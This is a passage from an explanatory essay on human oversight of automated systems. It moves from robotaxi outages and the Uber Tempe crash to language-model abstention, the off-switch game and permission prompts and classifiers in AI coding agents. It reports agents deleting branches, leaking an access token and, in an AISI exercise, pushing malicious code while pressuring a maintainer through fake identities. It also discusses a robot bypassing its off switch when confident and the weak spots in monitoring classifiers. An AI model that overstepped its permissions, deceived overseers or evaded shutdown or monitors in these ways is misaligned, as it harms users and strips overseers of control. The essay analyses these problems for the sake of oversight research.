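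The value of the confirmations depends on how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If assistants almost always said "go", the confirmations added delay and little safety. Markey asked the seven companies how often people help their cars and how often this help changes what the car does, but none would say how often people help.

### Koopman's criticism and the new rules

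Koopman considered the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on their combined safety.

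The queue example supports him on timing, since each minute of delay adds 20 stranded cars. Suspending the service would have stopped sending more cars into dark junctions, though the streets would not have cleared at once because cars carrying passengers still had to cross them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars, call in more staff or move requests to another centre if needed. This resembles a trading halt triggered by workload, and it doesn't require anyone to know why requests are increasing.

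Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also wanted to require further permits for companies whose fleets pass a certain size. Cummings called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

In April 2026, California adopted autonomous vehicle rules that it had been drafting since 2024. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones. Companies must respond to first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Remote assistants must meet standards for qualifications and training. The department can now limit the size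 of a company's fleet, while before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute hold, but it covers calls from first responders, not requests from cars. An order to leave an emergency zone also does little to help a car stuck at a junction waiting for an answer.

Another new rule requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes this as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. The 63 retrievals in San Francisco would probably count, but most of the nearly 1,600 stoppages would not if the cars eventually drove away by themselves. Requiring companies to report every unplanned stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane would reveal much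 more about whether help arrives in time.

The state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May 2026 (CPUC, 2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a forthcoming bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, for reporting, and for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's median latency is 0.15 seconds for assistants in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. The San Francisco stoppages lasted minutes, so a latency standard alone would not have affected them.

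### The Uber crash in Tempe

Unlike Waymo's cars, which stood still while they waited for human help, an Uber test car kept going on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

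| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | It finds a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
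| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her tracked path and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. These faults wasted more than four seconds.

Uber built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied to emergencies that called for braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. The software held off braking for that second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, it would brake hard only if this could prevent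 the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without trying to lessen the impact.

The car covered about 19 metres during that second. One second of braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared slows a car by about 16 mph, although a separate limit on how abruptly the brakes could act would have made the reduction smaller. Earlier braking might therefore have made the crash less severe, even if it was too late to prevent it.

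The safety driver, who was supposed to supervise the car and intervene if needed, was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and they named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

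They also blamed Uber. The company had recently cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Bainbridge thought people could not sustain such uneventful watching. Uber also relied mainly on her to handle emergencies in which its software held back the brakes without alerting her.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made the two systems work together and removed the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph instead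 of 45, so the original worry may still have been justified.

### When stopping is a safe fallback

When a car moving at speed is unsure about something in its path, it is usually safer to start braking and keep checking. But braking hard for a false alarm can cause a crash. In 2023, federal regulators investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, over inappropriate hard braking that had led to several rear-end collisions. Braking moderately while unsure, and harder as the evidence improves, is less risky than making an emergency stop for every shadow or waiting a full second to brake.

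How safe it is for a stopped car to stay put depends on where it is. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. That car should have stayed where it was until someone had looked underneath. On a freeway, a car stopped in a lane is a hazard, so pulling off the road is much better.

Engineers call a safe fallback state a "minimal risk condition". Smith wants a minimum standard for the term, and says a system that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. This seems right for long pauses. A few seconds' pause at a dark junction is harmless, and cautious human drivers do the same, but after several minutes the car is an obstruction.

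Other drivers can steer around one stopped taxi, but several at the same junction can block it. A car can't detect from its own position how many others are waiting, so the company has to monitor the number and withdraw cars from service before the queue gets long.

Each car also needs a fallback for when a remote assistant does not answer. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it could wait for perhaps 30 seconds, then take its turn if it has a clear view of the crossing traffic, or pull over to the kerb if it does not. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and the phone network together, so the fallback has to work without remote help.

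## Language models that abstain or ask

When a language model is unsure, it can say "I don't know" or ask the user a question. But it can also give a fluent wrong answer that looks like a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. To abstain at the right times, a model needs a usable measure of how likely it is to be wrong.

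### Measuring a model's uncertainty

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. By this measure, GPT-4 was well calibrated when it had only learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes such overconfidence partly to training from human ratings, which can reward a confident answer whether or not it is right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found a similar change in four families of small open models, whose overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about 9 percentage points after training on which answers people or other models prefer.

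Token probabilities are harder to use for free text because they also reflect the choice of words. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each wording gets a lower probability than the answer they share. One solution is to show the model its own answer in a new chat, ask whether it is correct and use the probability of "yes". That probability needs adjusting against questions with known answers, and Moon found that an adjustment made on one set of trivia questions worked poorly on another. Many companies also do not reveal their models' token probabilities.

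Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence in words. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a percentage with each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that says 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and honestly saying 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

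Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration. The Brier score is an imperfect test of calibration because it also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. The worst result, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is clearer evidence of poor calibration, since no calibrated model can average more than 0.25. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question despite its good score.

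Training a model to state its confidence accurately can make its answers worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a model that was right on 9% of questions and whose stated confidence was off by about 51 percentage points. After training with a standard reward for accurate probabilities, its confidence was off by only half a percentage point, but it got every question wrong, presumably because a wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns the maximum reward.

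Asking a model the same question several times can show whether it is uncertain without requiring it to state a confidence number. If it gives a different birthday each time, it probably doesn't know the birthday. The method requires several runs per question and misses errors that the model makes consistently. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, so two runs would often have given the same wrong answer.

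Developers can also train a model to decline to answer when it would otherwise guess. The user then sees a decision instead of a probability, and cannot tell whether the model nearly answered or had little chance of being right. The threshold for declining may also change between versions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower.

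### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace confident errors to two stages of development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but it has no pattern from which to work out a birthday that appears only once in the training data. They prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model will make errors on at least about 20% of all birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

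Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer when

p − L(1 − p) > 0

or equivalently

p > L/(1 + L)

If errors carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. If an error loses one point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the 75% penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An exam instruction to answer only when confidence exceeds t applies Chow's rule, as in breast screening.

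In an invented example, two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, their best guess is right a quarter of the time. One model guesses on those 40, and the other abstains.

| Points lost per error | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the guesser first, even though it made 30 errors and the other model made none.

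In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if their two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who judged the change by accuracy would reject it, but when each error lost one point, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

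Kalai and colleagues therefore want mainstream tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

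The arithmetic is sound, but how much of the problem it explains is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train two copies of a model under different grading schemes and compare them. Developers also have reasons to value a model that admits ignorance, regardless of how leaderboards score it.

Stating the penalty may not be enough for weaker models either. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if the model's confidence in its answer stayed the same. One version did this on 40% of the questions.

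Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. The models still barely responded to the threshold, so misjudging their own knowledge does not fully explain their trouble. A test that measures only how often a model abstains would not reveal this, because the extra abstention came from the wording.

### AbstentionBench and newer models

Some questions have no right answer, however much a model knows. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail or rest on a false premise, and others ask about matters of opinion, unknown facts or events too recent for the model's training data. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty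 or points out the problem, even without the words "I don't know".

The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since replaced. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often inventing the missing detail even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. A carefully worded instruction helped models abstain. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

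Later research supports the finding about reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that these models recognise an unsolvable problem and answer it anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions and attributed their weakness at abstaining to the reasoning training.

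The results from *ConfidenceBench* seem to conflict with this, since GPT-5 scored better at standard and high reasoning effort than at low effort. But most of those questions had answers that reasoning could reach, and the Brier score rewards a model for reaching them. In the dog dosage example, more reasoning cannot reveal the dog's weight, but it gives the model more opportunity to assume one.

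Current models know much more, and the best ones guess wrongly less often overall. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scores models on difficult factual questions by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In November 2025, it reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a harder version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of its answers right.

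Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to get right. Its high score comes more from knowing the answers than from declining when it doesn't. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions it fails to get right, the lowest rate of any model. That measure has a weakness, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third on it.

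*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested whether eight recent models abstain for the right reason. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that included an option to abstain. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Before the change, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with Claude models between 36% and 49%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points.

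Removing the right answer gives a model no reason to change its response if it could not identify that answer in the first place, which may partly explain why abstention rose so little. This cannot explain Terra's results. No model's abstention rate rose by more than 11 points, so Terra still chose a wrong answer at least 88% of the time when every answer was wrong. Abstention rates differed far more between companies' models than between questions with and without a right answer.

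Robots controlled by such models have a related problem, in that the models often fail to question instructions when they should. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models received photographs paired with such instructions. They abstained on 41% of the tasks in which the object was missing, but on only 2.6% of those in which the instruction could refer to more than one object. If a user tells a robot to fetch "the cup" and there are two on the table, even a full view of the scene doesn't show which one the user wants.

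### The off-switch game

When the doubt is about what the user wants, the user is the obvious person to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple game to work out when a machine would benefit from letting a person stop it. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for its user. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the user, but it does not know which the action is. It has three choices:

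- act at once, which bypasses the off switch
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and let the user either allow it or switch the robot off

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the user if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the user knows whether the action is good, proposing it first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the user switches the robot off whenever the action is bad. Leaving the off switch alone therefore gains the robot 4 on average. The robot has no incentive to resist being switched off, since a reliable user does that only when it is about to make a mistake.

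The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can become a loss if the user makes mistakes. In the last column below, the user stops 10% of good actions and allows 10% of bad ones.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Let a perfect user decide | Let a user who errs 10% of the time decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
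| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, the robot should let the user decide only if the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% confident does better by bypassing the switch if it has the less reliable user. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a user who is never wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate amount of uncertainty about their goals. A reply, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), stresses that this balance is delicate, because a robot that is too certain will ignore a user it considers irrational, and one that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is of little use. The basic game also leaves out the user's time. If answering each question takes a perfect user 1 point of effort, the results match those in the last column, and the robot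 should stop asking at 95% confidence.

A harder objection is that the robot may be wrongly certain. Its incentive to defer depends on its beliefs, so a mistaken robot would bypass the switch when the user most needs it. Ryan Carey made this point formally in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), using examples in which a programmer's error removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Even without an error, this incentive weakens as the robot learns about its user, because it has less to gain from asking. An off switch for a powerful system should therefore work whether or not the system has an incentive to allow it.

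The game also assumes that the machine's only goal is to achieve the user's goals. Developers do not build today's language models around an explicit estimate of those goals, so the result does not predict how the models will behave. But it explains why a well-designed assistant would ask about some tasks and not others.

### When Claude Code asks

The best public data on how often an AI system asks for clarification comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, which can edit files and run commands. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions increased faster, and were more than twice as frequent on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

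Claude itself classified the reasons for these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice of approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first and third clearly concern what the user wants. An agent without a password, for example, has to stop no matter how certain it is. Users interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%).

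People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and Claude's next stop.) Yet experienced users also let Claude run without approving each action more often, in more than 40% of sessions for those with 750 sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to watching and stepping in. Another possible explanation for the interruptions is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction. These figures cover only what users did, not whether Claude asked experienced users fewer questions.

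Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of the simplest actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% of the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting, may affect the numbers. Harder tasks also tend to involve more steps, so even an agent that asked at random would ask more often on them.

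Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks contain an ambiguity that would lead an agent to build the wrong thing. One agent asks a question in 20 tasks, including 9 of those 10. Another also asks in 20 tasks but chooses them at random, so it catches about 2 of the 10. The second agent interrupts the user as often as the first but misses about 8 of the serious misunderstandings instead of 1.

When a user interrupts to supply missing context, Claude may have carried on when it should have asked, although the user may also have thought of something that no question would have brought out. The developer could directly test whether the agent's questions are necessary by having it record its best guess before each one. If users nearly always confirmed the guess, most of the questions were unnecessary. The developer could also make the agent ask at a random sample of points where it would have continued, and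 count how often the answer changed its plan.

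## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Claude Code asks what the user wants when the model is uncertain, but a rule triggers its permission prompts regardless of the model's confidence. In the original default mode, Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file, which put a human in the loop in the strict sense.

Permission prompts exist because an agent can do damage that doesn't appear in the code it writes. A developer can read every line of a bug fix and not notice that the agent deleted a database while making it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In each case, the agent was working on its assigned task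 but went further than the user intended.

### How approval became routine

Users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to the March article. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. As with the SCHUFA credit scores, a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove carelessness.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had avoided some prompts by writing a rule that approved certain commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as approving everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

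Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the gap arises because a plan is a draft, and users may reject it just to change one step. But a plan is also easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files (a few reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine even if the script contains harmful code.

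Approval fatigue also appears in developers' self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either, since developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not.

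Records of code review show a similar but weaker trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months in the same projects. The approval rate for agents' changes may have risen because the agents improved, and the study had no measure of code quality to rule this out.

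### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that decides whether to block an action in its new "auto mode".

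The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The published figures are enough to calculate how many commands both caught.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

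The testers had little reason to refuse a command, because they were paid to finish an exercise on a machine that held nothing of value. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch at work. Developers might look harder when working with a real customer database. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

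The decline during sessions is more informative, because the stakes were just as low at the start. But Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects who they were rather than fatigue. The experiment also did not measure how many harmless commands either side would have blocked. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

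People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

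Yan's study was also a simulation, so low stakes cannot explain why the testers did so much worse. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each with a description of the action, and had practised on examples beforehand. Any of these differences could have helped, though the actions were also different. A third group set standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

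Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions had real consequences, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems raised more false alarms about auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

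### What replaced the prompts

Auto mode became the default on three of Claude Code's subscription plans in August 2026. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The March article describes how it handles an action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo. The user's own narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode ignores those broad enough to allow almost anything.
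2. Every other action goes to the classifier, which is itself a language model. In its first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage considers it again with step-by-step reasoning and may clear it.
4. If the second stage also objects, the action does not run. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user.
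5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The user is now mostly on the loop rather than in it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something. The classifier also does not receive the web pages or files that the agent has read, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate program scans these. This makes the classifier more independent of the agent than a user who relies on the agent's summary. But like the agent, the classifier is a Claude model, and it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

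The two stages make different trade-offs between the two kinds of error, as the March results show.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The company had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

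It has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against the same models without safeguards.

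### What the rates mean for 100,000 actions

Suppose that agents at a company take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The table applies the published rates.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, at the March rates | 83 | 17 | About 400 |
| Classifier, at the rate in the tester experiment | 89 | 11 | Not measured |
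| People, at the rate in the tester experiment | 14 | 86 | Not measured |

These rates come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. The March miss rate comes from 52 real cases, the false-block rate from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, and the other two rates from commands planted in front of testers. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. They also show that people sometimes refuse actions during real work.

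At the March rates, the classifier blocks about 483 of 100,000 actions, and only about one in six of those is dangerous. That is tolerable because after a false block the agent usually needs just one more attempt. People's time may also be better spent reviewing only the blocked actions. Approving all 100,000 actions at five seconds each takes 139 hours, and only one in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions could spend a minute on each and finish in about eight hours, but would never see the 17 dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

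### Designing for the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers have put the agent's needs ahead of the overseer's, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to get a task done while supervising the agent, and each prompt delays the task. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users also lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

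It also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its models to win approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads well, the models will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to treat expert attention as scarce. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking for approval at each step. Employers could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or a different task. They could also assign a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the work, and have staff regularly do the work without AI.

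The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill, because a fall from 17% to 5% within one session is too fast for anyone to have forgotten how to recognise a dangerous command. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper gives no example of it. Its remedies do not depend on either claim, and reserving attention for consequential choices fits with auto mode. Auto mode saves time by letting agents work longer without interruption, but Mitchell and colleagues want some of that time spent on keeping reviewers competent. They doubt that better tools alone will be enough, because no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or does not understand the work.

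Experienced developers have already moved their attention away from an agent's individual actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in summer 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Most saw little need to, partly because they gave agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so mistakes have more time to build up before anyone looks.

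Some developers also took shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed the plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers tended to trust agents most on unfamiliar technology, where they were least able to check the work. One had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings may not hold at other workplaces.

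### A harmful change that a maintainer refused

People have also stopped an agent when real harm was possible. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise 122 times with the models' internet access open and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

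SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the maintainer had help from a student outside the project, who had warned that the code was malicious. Replies from the agent's two accounts made the student doubt the warning. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

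The maintainer and the student had advantages that someone facing a permission prompt usually lacks. The change stayed out of the project unless the maintainer accepted it. Both could test the code instead of relying on the agent's description, and neither needed the agent's task to succeed. The student also used an AI model for evidence but still made the judgement.

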